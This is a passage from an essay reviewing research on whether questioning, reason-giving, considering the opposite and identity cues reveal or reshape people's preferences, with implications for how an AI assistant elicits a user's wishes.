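Of the 60 people who broke the principle, 32 (53%) adopted it after reading an argument for it. Of the other 87, 33 (38%) rejected it after reading an argument against it. So 65 people switched, but the number breaking the principle only went from 60 to 61. If the economists had given an argument only to the first group, they might have concluded that about half of all violations are mistakes.

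For many of the 44%, the argument seems more likely to have acted as one more frame than to have helped them discover what they already wanted. Discovery would require that all of them had initially misreported what they wanted, and that each happened to receive the argument that corrected the mistake. However, Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did, so the participants weren't simply obeying the experimenters.

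### Letting people choose the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to confront participants without an argument from the experimenter. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, first selected rules to be used to make choices for them. Under one rule, if they preferred the first gamble to the second and the second to the third, they would get the first over the third. On average, about 85% of participants selected each of six such rules. Participants then chose between gambles themselves, and those who had selected a rule broke it no less often than those who had not.

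Finally, the participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the gambles they had chosen. They could give up the rule, change the gambles, do both or leave everything alone. Of the 468 conflicts, they resolved 47% by changing the gambles and 13% by giving up the rule, and they left 37% as they were. In the remaining 3%, they changed both or made changes that did not remove the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a revision as the correction of a mistake because, they argue, people know strictly more when they revise their answers than when they first gave them.

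This is better evidence for discovery than Savage's story. The participants had endorsed the rules themselves, and nothing on the screen indicated whether they should change the rule or their gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, to see whether people would follow anything that looked official. Few people selected these reversed rules. When those who did made choices that conflicted with them, they gave up the rule in 35% of conflicts and changed their gambles to fit it in only 20%.

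The contrast disappeared in an online version with 500 people, which tested one rule, *independence*. Under this rule, people who prefer one gamble to another should keep that preference when both are mixed in equal measure with a third. People changed their gambles to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24%. For the reversed rule, which makes no sense as advice, the figures were 31% and 22%. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that online participants paid less attention. Even so, if people revise towards a rule and its opposite at the same rate, a revision is weak evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

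People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their gambles to fit the independence rule as to drop the rule, while people with higher scores did each about equally often. One participant said the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". That person may still have been undecided and used the rule to decide.

How people revise depends on how the confrontation is designed. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the reversed rules, whose presence might have made the ordinary ones look good by comparison. They called the rules "choice assistants", displayed the gambles in a way that showed what people might regret, and had everyone reconsider all their choices, including those that conflicted with no rule. Endorsement of the four rules they tested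 ranged from 40% to 83%. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional.

Part of the difference from the earlier study comes from who was counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had selected the rule, so anyone who rejected it from the start and broke it on purpose was left out of their figures. When Herweg and colleagues also left out such people, the intentional share for the rule about ranking three gambles fell from 73% to 43%. But showing the gambles in the earlier format made little difference to these shares.

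How often people revise their choices also depends on the rule they have broken. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study, people changed their gambles in 78% of conflicts with the rule that an option chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the other two is removed, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a preregistered replication with 451 people. They conclude that people treat violations of the removal rule and the ranking rule as mistakes, but not violations of the other four. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of the more complicated rules even when someone points it out.

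Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used no abstract rules. They asked people about retirement investments in several frames that should have led to the same choice, pointed out where the answers conflicted and let people reconsider. On average, people revised towards consistency. We would expect this if they had misunderstood some of the frames, and financial choices are complicated enough for that to be common.

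### What a revision can tell us

The evidence that reflection reveals what people endorse is strongest where the conflict is easy to see and they have already accepted the rule they broke. Even then, they may discover only that they want their answers to agree. There is usually more than one way to achieve this, and wanting consistency does not determine which answer they should change. Some economists would therefore rely only on choices that stay the same however the question is framed, but when someone's answers conflict, there is no such choice to rely on.

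Suppose the assistant asks the woman both questions, and she says yes to the promotion as someone with a career and no as a parent. She might agree that she can't act on both answers. The assistant could then say, "You stood behind the promotion a minute ago. Has the question about your children changed that?" Or it could say, "You don't stand behind this as a parent. Did the question about your career carry you away?" Both wordings describe her answers accurately, but each treats a different answer as the one she has to defend. If she would keep the promotion after the first wording and drop it after the second, pointing out the conflict has not revealed which answer she endorsed.

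## Whether giving reasons reports a stance or alters it

To find out whether the woman's yes is a considered one, an assistant will probably ask her why she wants the promotion. Someone who can explain her view seems more likely to have thought about it than someone who can't. But asking why assumes that she knows what led her to say yes, and that putting it into words doesn't change her answer.

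In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged the first assumption. They argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own behaviour and, when asked for a reason, give one that sounds plausible. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and people instead described differences they thought they had noticed in the stockings.

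Position may have changed how the stockings felt, though. If people worked from left to right and the last pair seemed softest, "it was softer" accurately describes what persuaded them, even if it doesn't explain why the pair seemed soft. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. Even in 1977, he and Nisbett allowed that people can know their own feelings. So the woman could know that she wants the promotion and still be wrong about why.

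That mistake would be harmless if it affected only her explanation. Wilson's later experiments suggest that it can also change what she wants.

### Explaining a taste for jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams from across a ranking of 45 that *Consumer Reports* magazine had made with the help of trained tasters. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe the procedure in *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. After tasting, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The experimenter told them this was only to organise their thoughts, and had the lists thrown away. The other group wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. A second experimenter, who didn't know which group each student was in, then had everyone rate the jams anonymously.

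The second group's ratings agreed fairly well with the experts', with an average rank correlation of 0.55. The average was 0.11 among the students who had given reasons. For comparison, a student who ranked the five jams as the experts did, but swapped their first and third choices, would have a correlation of 0.6. If she swapped their first and fourth choices instead, it would be 0.1.

In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Students who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's choices. The same was true of students who evaluated every attribute of every course, perhaps because considering so many attributes made the courses seem more alike.

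Wilson and Schooler propose that people often react to something before they have words for the reaction. When they look for reasons, they find ones that are easy to say and sound sensible, such as how chunky the jam is, even if these had little to do with how they felt. If the reasons favour a different verdict, people adopt it.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raise doubts about the jam study in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Students' ratings closely matched the liking they had expressed in their reasons, perhaps simply because they wanted to be consistent. Most had also tasted all five jams before writing, so they had to describe each from memory. In an early version, students who wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed better with the experts, but there were only five of them.

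The bolder claim that people choose better when they don't think at all has not held up well. In one well-known study, 60% of people who solved anagrams before choosing picked the best of several fictional cars, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no such advantage. Newell and Shanks add that most people choose the option their own priorities favour, whether or not they have deliberated. These results weaken the popular idea that careful thought spoils decisions, but they don't refute the jam study, because the experiments compared thinking with distraction and didn't ask anyone to explain a preference.

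### Choosing a poster and living with it

Agreement with experts is a strange standard for a preference, because a student who likes the 32nd-ranked jam best hasn't made a mistake. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore looked at whether people stayed happy with what they chose.

In one experiment, 43 female students saw five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters from 1 to 9. The experimenter then said the study was over, offered each student a poster as a gift and left the room while she took one. About three weeks later, a caller who didn't know which group each student had been in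 asked her whether she still had the poster, whether she had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and what she would sell it for.

| | Wrote about studies and career | Gave reasons for liking or disliking the posters |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the two art posters | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the three humorous posters | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
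| Satisfaction weeks later (0 is about average) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The students gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For the art posters, the averages were 1.59 and 1.20. Yet the control group strongly preferred the art, so its appeal must be harder to put into words than that of the humorous posters.

About 95% of the control group took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who gave reasons. By the arithmetic used for the career and parent questions, at least 31 students in 100 would have taken an art poster if not asked for reasons and a humorous one if asked. The sample was small, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

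Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded once the poster was on the wall, and each student went back to her usual way of judging pictures. If so, the students had something like a standing preference, which asking why had temporarily displaced. That would support the uncovering view, though it would also make asking why a poor way to uncover a preference. But the researchers hadn't measured how much the students liked the posters beforehand, and on the phone they asked each student only about the poster she had taken. Students who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than the control group, which is hard to explain as a return to their usual taste.

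The effect seems to depend on how much people know. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the art posters 5.6 on average, compared with 7.4 in the control group. Among those who had taken more courses, the averages were 6.5 and 6.3 respectively. An earlier study of political attitudes found a similar difference. Someone whose beliefs all favour the same verdict will reach it whichever reasons come to mind first. Similarly, in the sampling model, a woman with mostly favourable considerations says yes to any fair question.

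Having to justify a choice can also push people towards the option that is easiest to justify. Goldsmith, Friedman and Dhar, in *You Don't Blow Your Diet on Twinkies*, studied choices in which every option conflicted with another goal, such as two indulgent desserts for a person trying to lose weight. Asking people to justify their choice made them more likely to take the more indulgent option, because that one seemed worth breaking the diet for.

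The woman can easily explain the case for the promotion, since the salary and the title are already in words. She may find it harder to say what is so good about being at home at bedtime, when on most evenings nothing much happens. If the assistant asks her to explain herself, she may come to favour the promotion because it is easier to defend, even though the question "why" is neutral.

### Values that people have rarely had to defend

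Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are often truisms, which are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire had found that people firmly believed truisms, such as that they should brush their teeth regularly, but were easily swayed when someone argued against them, because they had never needed to defend them. If values are like this too, a person can hold one strongly with few reasons ready.

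Maio and Olson predicted that analysing reasons would change people's values, and in their first experiment it did. In the second, ratings changed only among people who had not received supporting reasons from the researchers. In the third, the effect appeared across people with a range of characteristics. In a 2003 follow-up, Mark Bernard, Maio and Olson again found that people rated their values differently when they analysed their reasons.

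The second experiment is the most relevant to an assistant. The supporting reasons may have kept people from talking themselves out of a value they really held, but the researchers had supplied those reasons. If an assistant gave the woman several good arguments for ambition and then asked why she valued it, her answer might stay the same because the assistant had chosen what she would think of. A rating that survives analysis is better evidence of a settled stance when the person came up with the reasons herself.

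Reasons can also help people live up to a value. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) tested whether thinking of reasons for a value affects behaviour more than simply being reminded of it. People who thought of reasons for equality went on to behave in a more egalitarian way. They may have held the value all along without acting on it. So asking people why they hold a value can weaken some people's commitment to it and lead others to take it more seriously.

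### Defending an answer one did not give

In the studies so far, people explained their own preferences. A stranger line of research has people explain preferences they never expressed. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues introduced the method, called *choice blindness*, in 2005:

1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two faces, and the participant points to the one he finds more attractive.
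2. The experimenter lays both photographs face down and slides one across the table.
3. Usually it is the one he chose. On a few trials, the experimenter uses a card trick to give him the other one.
4. The participant picks it up and explains why he chose it.
5. The experimenter notes whether he objects, and asks at the end whether anything seemed odd.

People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many then gave reasons that could not have led to their real choice. One participant praised a woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

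In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg adapted the trick to moral opinions. They asked people in a Swedish park to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements on a clipboard. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper came off it and stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering reversed versions of two statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that an action could be permissible even if it harmed the innocent now appeared to have agreed that it could not. The experimenter then asked for an explanation. People noticed between a third and a half of these reversals at the time, and about half of them argued clearly, at least once, for the opposite of what they had originally said.

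In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues ran two experiments on political attitudes, with 140 and 232 people. They altered some of the participants' answers to show the opposite position. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while another also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had shifted towards the altered answers, but the group that gave arguments had shifted considerably more. Both groups had seen the same kind of false answer, so the difference is good evidence that giving reasons can itself change an attitude, for at least a week.

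These experiments show that a person can explain a position fluently and sincerely without having held it, so an assistant can't treat the quality of the woman's explanation as proof that her yes came first. They do not show manufacture in the strict sense, because the experimenter in effect tells people something false about what they said, and a fair wording contains nothing false. But an assistant could deceive her in the same way by accident. If it wrongly summarised an earlier message as "you said that rank matters to you" and asked why, she might correct it, or she might start explaining.

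### Choice blindness in people who rate AI answers

Developers often train AI models on human ratings, which they collect by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Wu tested whether raters would notice if the answer they chose was swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty online participants each had four trials in which the next page showed the rejected answer and said they had selected it. They objected to only 9% of the swaps. One participant had preferred an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer as their choice, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

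Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. But a model can reread what it wrote earlier in the conversation, so it could correct the claim without knowing its own preferences. When Wu had the models give their initial choice as a letter, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, but only four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept the false claims, and six still rejected nearly all of them.

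### Politeness, inattention and weak attitudes

A person who doesn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. She may think she misremembered, or may not want to embarrass the experimenter. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10% of 87 adolescents detected a swap at the time, but more than half reported it when researchers asked later (though the later question may have suggested it to some of them). In Wu's study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them described the trick afterwards even though they had never objected to it. Other participants defended their original answer while looking at the other one, so they had evidently kept something of their first judgement.

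Detection rates also vary widely with the task. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected about 41% of swapped ratings of how sympathetic someone seemed. As the title indicates, forgetting one's answer is not enough to explain the effect. Detection rose from 35% on the first swap to 47% on the third, so people seem to have become more alert, which suggests that some of the early misses came from not expecting a trick.

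Many of the choices also matter little to the people making them, who have little reason to defend a preference between two strangers' faces or two answers about Lucifer. The woman has thought about her evenings for weeks, and would probably object at once if the assistant said she had turned the promotion down. But personal involvement is not a reliable safeguard. The adolescents did no better when the choice was more relevant to them. In the political experiments, people with stronger analytical skills were more likely to correct the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics were not.

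### When changing one's mind is an improvement

A change in attitude after giving reasons need not be a distortion. Wilson and colleagues accept that the new attitude might be better informed, and note that people would do well to examine and change some reactions, such as racial prejudice. Moran holds that a person's desires ought to respond to her judgement of what is worth wanting. If the woman values rank only because everyone around her does, and finds when asked that she cannot justify it, she may be right to value it less.

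Having no good reason feels much the same as being unable to put one into words. Suppose she tells the assistant that she wants the promotion "for the recognition", hears how that sounds, and starts to doubt her yes. She may have discovered that her motive was poor. Or "recognition" may have been the nearest word for something she had better reason to want, such as the chance to decide how her department treats people.

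The assistant could ask how she feels when she pictures herself in the job, without asking her to explain the feeling. Wilson and colleagues report that focusing on feelings doesn't disrupt attitudes the way analysing reasons does, although it can make a feeling stronger. If she feels keen on the job and her reasons also favour it, her yes looks less like a product of what was easy to say. If the two disagree, she has learned something useful about her yes, but she still has to decide which to trust.

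## Asking people to consider the opposite

An assistant that asks the woman why she wants the promotion asks only for reasons in favour of wanting it. It could also ask why she might be wrong to want it. Psychologists call this technique *consider the opposite* and have tested it mostly as a way to improve people's judgements about facts.

In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two research reports, one concluding that executions deter murder and one concluding that they don't. In an earlier experiment of this kind, people on each side had found the report they agreed with more convincing, and both sides had become more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. This time, the researchers told some participants to be as objective as a judge or juror, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would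 have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

The instruction to be unbiased made little difference, but people who considered the opposite judged the reports more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme. They were probably not just trying to please the experimenters, since the instruction to be unbiased made the experimenters' wishes at least as clear. People seem to need a procedure for being fair more than encouragement. An assistant that told the woman to think honestly about the promotion would only be encouraging her.

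### What the instruction brings to mind

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried the instruction on experts. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and car dealers and asked what it was worth, after suggesting either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks himself. People's estimates usually drift towards a number they have just considered, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Half of the experts gave their estimates straight away. The experimenter told the others that a friend of his thought the suggested price was too high (or too low), and asked them what argued against it. Their average estimates, in marks, were:

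| Suggested price | Estimate given straight away | Estimate after arguing against the suggested price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between the estimates | 1,043 | 347 |

Asking experts to argue against the suggested price reduced the gap between their estimates by two-thirds. Some of that reduction may have come from a friend's opinion contradicting the suggested price, which only the experts asked to argue had heard.

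Mussweiler and colleagues think a mechanic who hears "5,000 marks" tests whether the car could be worth that much by looking for facts that fit, such as clean bodywork. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when he estimates the price himself. Arguing against the price makes him think of the facts he had passed over. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues, in *Selective hypothesis testing*, trace many other biases to the same habit of testing one possibility at a time, though they note that it is often an efficient way to reach a satisfactory judgement.

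The alternative that people consider need not be the opposite. For *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman had 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Each had given equal numbers of risky and cautious answers on a test, so the information showed no link between taking risks and success. Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why there might be no connection. Others explained two of these possibilities or none. Everyone then estimated the actual correlation:

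| What students explained | Average estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 |
| Only why risk-takers might be better | 0.65 |
| Only why there might be no connection | 0.29 |
| Only why risk-takers might be worse | −0.17 |
| Any two of the three | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Explaining one possibility changed students' own beliefs a lot, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Explaining a second possibility brought their beliefs back to about 0.32, the average among students who had explained nothing, regardless of which two possibilities they explained or in which order. But the case histories contained no correlation, so the second explanation undid the effect of the first without correcting what the students presumably already believed, that firefighters need to take risks.

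If the career question has drawn the woman away from an earlier leaning, asking about any plausible alternative might bring her back to it. For example, the assistant could ask about applying next year instead of about turning the job down.

### When counter-reasons are hard to find

Asking for reasons against a view can also strengthen it. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to think that an outcome was likely all along once they know it. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, most learned who had won, and some of these then listed ways in which the other side could have won. The researchers asked what chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the result:

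| Group | Average estimated chance of victory |
|---|---|
| Not told who won (rated one of the two sides) | 48% |
| Told who won, listed no alternatives | 58% |
| Told who won, asked for 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Told who won, asked for 10 alternatives | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternatives came up with almost nine on average, yet they thought the actual result more likely than the other students did. They rated the difficulty of the task at a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for students asked for two. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as evidence that there weren't many other possible outcomes.

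In the first experiment, students estimated the chance that the losing side could have won. The average was 45% after they were asked for two alternatives and 24% after they were asked for ten.

The backfire seems to come at least partly from how hard the task feels, not just from poor alternatives at the end of a long list. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, Sanna, Schwarz and a colleague produced the same backfire by having people contract their brow muscles, as they might when concentrating hard. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people asked to list 12 alternatives to the result of a football game or an election showed no backfire if they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

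The evidence that a short list helps is weaker, because the 54% among students asked for two alternatives did not differ reliably from the 58% among those asked for none.

Something similar happens when people judge themselves. In 1991, Schwarz and others found that people who recalled 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. If the assistant asked the woman for ten reasons against the promotion, she might run out after four and conclude that the case against it was weak. She probably wouldn't blame a lack of knowledge, because the subject is her own life.

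### Correcting a search or pushing the person

Researchers usually have a standard for improvement in these experiments. A car has a market price, and learning who won a war shouldn't change what someone thinks she would have predicted. There may be no such standard for the woman's endorsement if she had no settled stance before the assistant asked.

The car study suggests a partial solution, because it mainly measured how close the two groups came to each other, not to the right price. Researchers could ask some users the career question and others the parent question, then have everyone consider the opposite. If the gap between the groups shrank, the instruction would have removed some of the effect of wording, and researchers could tell this without knowing what any user really endorsed.

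The sampling model shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, the woman's considerations averaged about +0.7 after the career question and −1 after the parent question. If asking her for a reason against the promotion adds the children's ages (−2) to the first set, its average falls to 0. If asking her for a reason in favour adds her years of work (+3) to the second set, its average rises to 0. She is then undecided under either wording, which seems fair given that her five considerations average only +0.2.

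But suppose she had already weighed all five and leaned slightly towards yes. If the assistant then asks for a reason against the promotion, she can only think about bedtime again. If bedtime now counts twice, her average falls from +0.2 to about −0.3 and her answer changes to no, even though there was nothing to correct.

Mussweiler and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after considering an arbitrary figure of 20% or 80%. Listing three arguments for an event raised their estimates and listing three against it lowered them, whether or not the arguments opposed the figure. They accept that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgement if people correct for an influence that wasn't there. Someone could check an estimate of a car's price, but when the woman changes her mind about the promotion,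 the assistant can't tell from the change whether its question corrected a lopsided search or pushed her.

### Counsellors who ask for one side on purpose

One-sided questions can change how people see themselves, even when they answer truthfully. In 1981, Russell Fazio and two colleagues asked some people questions that drew out sociable answers, such as "What would you do to liven up a party?", and asked others questions that drew out shy ones. Nearly everyone can answer both kinds truthfully. Those who had answered the sociable questions later described themselves as more outgoing than the others did, and behaved more sociably towards a stranger.

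In *motivational interviewing*, counsellors deliberately ask one-sided questions. The psychologist William Miller introduced the method in 1983 to help people with drinking problems, many of whom both want and don't want to change. The counsellor encourages *change talk*, the client's reasons for changing. She responds respectfully to *sustain talk*, the client's reasons for staying the same, but tries not to strengthen it. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) proposes that the method works partly through the counsellor's empathy and partly through this selective encouragement.

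Experiments show that counsellors can increase change talk, but it is less clear that change talk leads to change. In 2014, Molly Magill and colleagues pooled 12 studies of drinking, drug use and other addictive behaviour. Counsellors who used more of the method's techniques tended to hear more change talk (a correlation of 0.26), but change talk barely predicted how clients did later (0.06, not statistically significant). Sustain talk predicted worse results (−0.24), though perhaps only because clients who were less ready to change argued against it more.

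The main alternative is *decisional balance*, in which the counsellor asks equally about both sides. The counsellor can then have the person consider the opposite without first assuming which side they have neglected. Benjamin Franklin recommended a similar method in a letter of 1772. He observed that people rarely have all the reasons for and against a hard decision in mind at once, so he wrote them in two columns over three or four days.

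However, weighing both sides can affect people who are undecided. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a trial with 509 US college students who drank heavily. Some had a motivational interview, some had one with an added decisional balance exercise, in which they weighed both sides, and some had only an assessment. After a month, the students who had the basic interview had improved more than those who were only assessed, but those who had also done the exercise had not. The researchers thought the exercise had reminded students of what they enjoyed about drinking. Similarly, *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening* suggests that exploring people's mixed feelings may have made some of them more reluctant to be screened.

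From a clinic's point of view, the exercise failed. But it did not clearly give a worse account of what the students endorsed, since their enjoyment of drinking was a real consideration that the basic interview covered less.

In 2012, Gergana Nenkov and Peter Gollwitzer reported four experiments in which people considered the good and bad consequences of pursuing a goal. People who were still deciding whether to pursue it became less committed, while those who had already decided became more committed. So considering both sides might strengthen the woman's yes if she made up her mind last winter, or weaken her interest in the job if she is undecided. But Nenkov and Gollwitzer think people who had decided were defending their choice, and she might also defend a yes that the career question had produced a minute earlier.

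### Whether change talk comes from the client

Miller and Rollnick, in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, deny that motivational interviewing tricks people into doing what the counsellor wants. The client supplies the reasons, which supports their denial, but the counsellor influences which reasons the client dwells on. The trial protocol *Effectiveness and feasibility of a motivational interviewing intake (MII) intervention* has counsellors strategically reinforce clients' talk of change "to increase its frequency and strength across the session".

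Suppose a client tells a counsellor that he wants to be sober for his daughter but would miss his friends at the pub, and the counsellor asks only about his daughter. The counsellor has drawn out a reason he already had, because he cared about her before the session. But if he leaves determined to stop drinking, and would have left undecided had the counsellor asked as much about his friends, the choice of questions partly caused his determination.

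In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, Miller says counsellors should consciously choose whether to steer towards a particular change or stay neutral, which he calls *equipoise*. A counsellor has a good reason to take sides against a dangerous addiction, but the assistant has no comparable reason to take sides on the promotion. However, if asking equally about both sides tends to weaken undecided people's commitment, an assistant that always did so might unintentionally leave more users in their present jobs.

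### Counter-arguments from AI systems

Some designers want AI systems to raise opposing views. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) recommends that an AI devil's advocate in group decisions give specific, well-supported counter-arguments instead of general ones. If the system supplies the arguments, people don't have to struggle to find them, so the backfire that Sanna and colleagues found may be less likely. However, the system then determines what people think about. A language model could give the woman ten fluent arguments for or against the promotion in seconds.

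Asking questions leaves people to do more of the thinking themselves. In a trial described in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants talked for seven minutes with an AI "reflection partner" before discussing a policy in groups of three. The AI was instructed to stay neutral, help people separate what they knew from what they assumed, and explore opposing views with them. A second group spent the same time writing answers to three fixed questions on the same themes, and a third watched an unrelated video. This design can show whether a conversation has any effect beyond that of written questions, but it can't isolate the effect of considering the opposite, because both reflecting groups also had to state their views and examine what they knew.

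In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 participants either talked aloud with an AI model about feminism or recorded their own views alone. The model argued that feminism had gone too far, argued that it had not gone far enough, or was not instructed to take a side. Comparing the conversations in which it had no such instructions with the recordings can separate the model's influence from the effect of putting one's views into words. But every participant voiced an opinion, so the experiment can't measure the effect of voicing one. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how AI models influence views on policy proposals, comes closer to allowing that measurement because its control participants chatted with the AI about travel.

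These experiments are about public questions, where the opposing view is usually someone else's. But the woman holds both views about the promotion herself, so if the assistant asks how someone opposed to the promotion might reason, she can answer by thinking as the parent she wants to be.

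## Which self a question brings forward

To think as the parent she wants to be, the woman has to bring her role as a parent to the front of her mind. *Identity salience* is how prominent a role or group membership is in a person's mind at a given moment. It can change within minutes, as when the woman turns from a work email to a child's homework.

Sociologists use "salience" a little differently. In *The Causal Ordering of Prominence and Salience in Identity Theory*, Brenner, Serpe and Stryker (2014) define salience as how readily someone acts on an identity across situations, and prominence as how much the identity matters to her. Being a mother could matter more to the woman than anything else, and she could still not be thinking about it while she types a message about a job. An assistant could ask which role matters most to her, but that answer can change too. Kuo and Margalit found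 that the identity people say they most belong to varies significantly in the same person over time, and that the situation can strongly influence it.

### The same students as scholars and as socialisers

*Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (Shafir, 2003) describes two experiments that Shafir ran with Robyn LeBoeuf. In the first, half of the undergraduates answered a short survey on subjects such as co-ed bathrooms, which the researchers expected to bring campus social life to mind. The other half answered a survey about political issues, which the researchers expected to make them feel more like scholars. Everyone then made hypothetical choices between a serious item and a more frivolous one, such as *The Economist* and *Cosmopolitan*. Students who had answered the political survey chose the serious items significantly more often.

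The participants in the second experiment were born in East Asia and had lived in the United States for almost 16 years on average. Some read everything in Chinese and named a Chinese landmark they had visited or would like to visit. Others read everything in English and named an American one. Both groups then answered questions about choosing an unusual colour for a car, ordering a new dish, returning a favour and cooperating with another player in a game. Answers were more typically American after the English version. The language itself may have had an effect, though, since someone who mostly uses Chinese with relatives might answer questions in Chinese as she would answer her relatives.

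*The conflicting choices of alternating selves* (LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk, 2010) reports the same pattern for roles such as student and family member and for Chinese and American identities. People's choices followed whichever identity was salient, but only if they held that identity and identified with it.

That limit counts against the idea that a question about a role simply creates a preference, because a preference created that way should have appeared in everyone. A question about parenthood, for example, seems to affect only parents. But people who identify with a role also tend to have more considerations connected with it. The sampling model, in which people average whatever comes to mind, therefore predicts the same limit without assuming that each role comes with a stance.

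LeBoeuf and her colleagues also found that people were less satisfied with a choice if a different identity was salient when they evaluated it. If the woman accepts the promotion while thinking about her career, she may like the decision less at bedtime. This wouldn't show that she had chosen wrongly, because if she had turned the job down while thinking as a parent, she might have regretted it in Monday's meeting.

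Shafir points out that outside the laboratory, the salient identity is unlikely to be random. Generals make decisions in settings that make them feel like generals, and investors in settings full of talk about money, so their decisions may be more extreme than their "true average". Someone who opens an AI assistant at her desk to work on her CV is probably thinking as a professional before it asks her anything. She might then answer as a professional even if the question mentions no role.

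### Identity and patience

Benjamin, Choi and Strickland (2007), in *Social Identity and Preferences*, tested whether reminding people of a social identity changes their choices about real money. Their first experiment had 137 Harvard undergraduates, 71 of Asian descent and 66 of white descent. Half answered questions about their family's languages and how many generations had lived in the United States, and the others answered questions about meal plans and cable television. All then chose repeatedly between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one a week later.

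Asian-American students became much more patient after the questions about their family. For one set of choices, the median weekly interest rate they required to wait fell from 8.8% to 2.1%. White students' choices did not change, and neither group became more or less willing to gamble.

The second experiment, with 511 students at two other universities, gave less clear results. Black students whose families had long lived in the United States became more patient after a question about race, but the effect was strong at one university and weak at the other. Black students from immigrant families showed no such change. Questions about gender affected neither patience nor risk-taking in men or women. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested many hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some of the positive results are due to chance.

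They explain such effects with a simple model, in which a person's choice is a weighted average of what she would prefer if identity played no part and what her group's norm prescribes:

*choice = (1 − w) × preference without identity + w × group norm*

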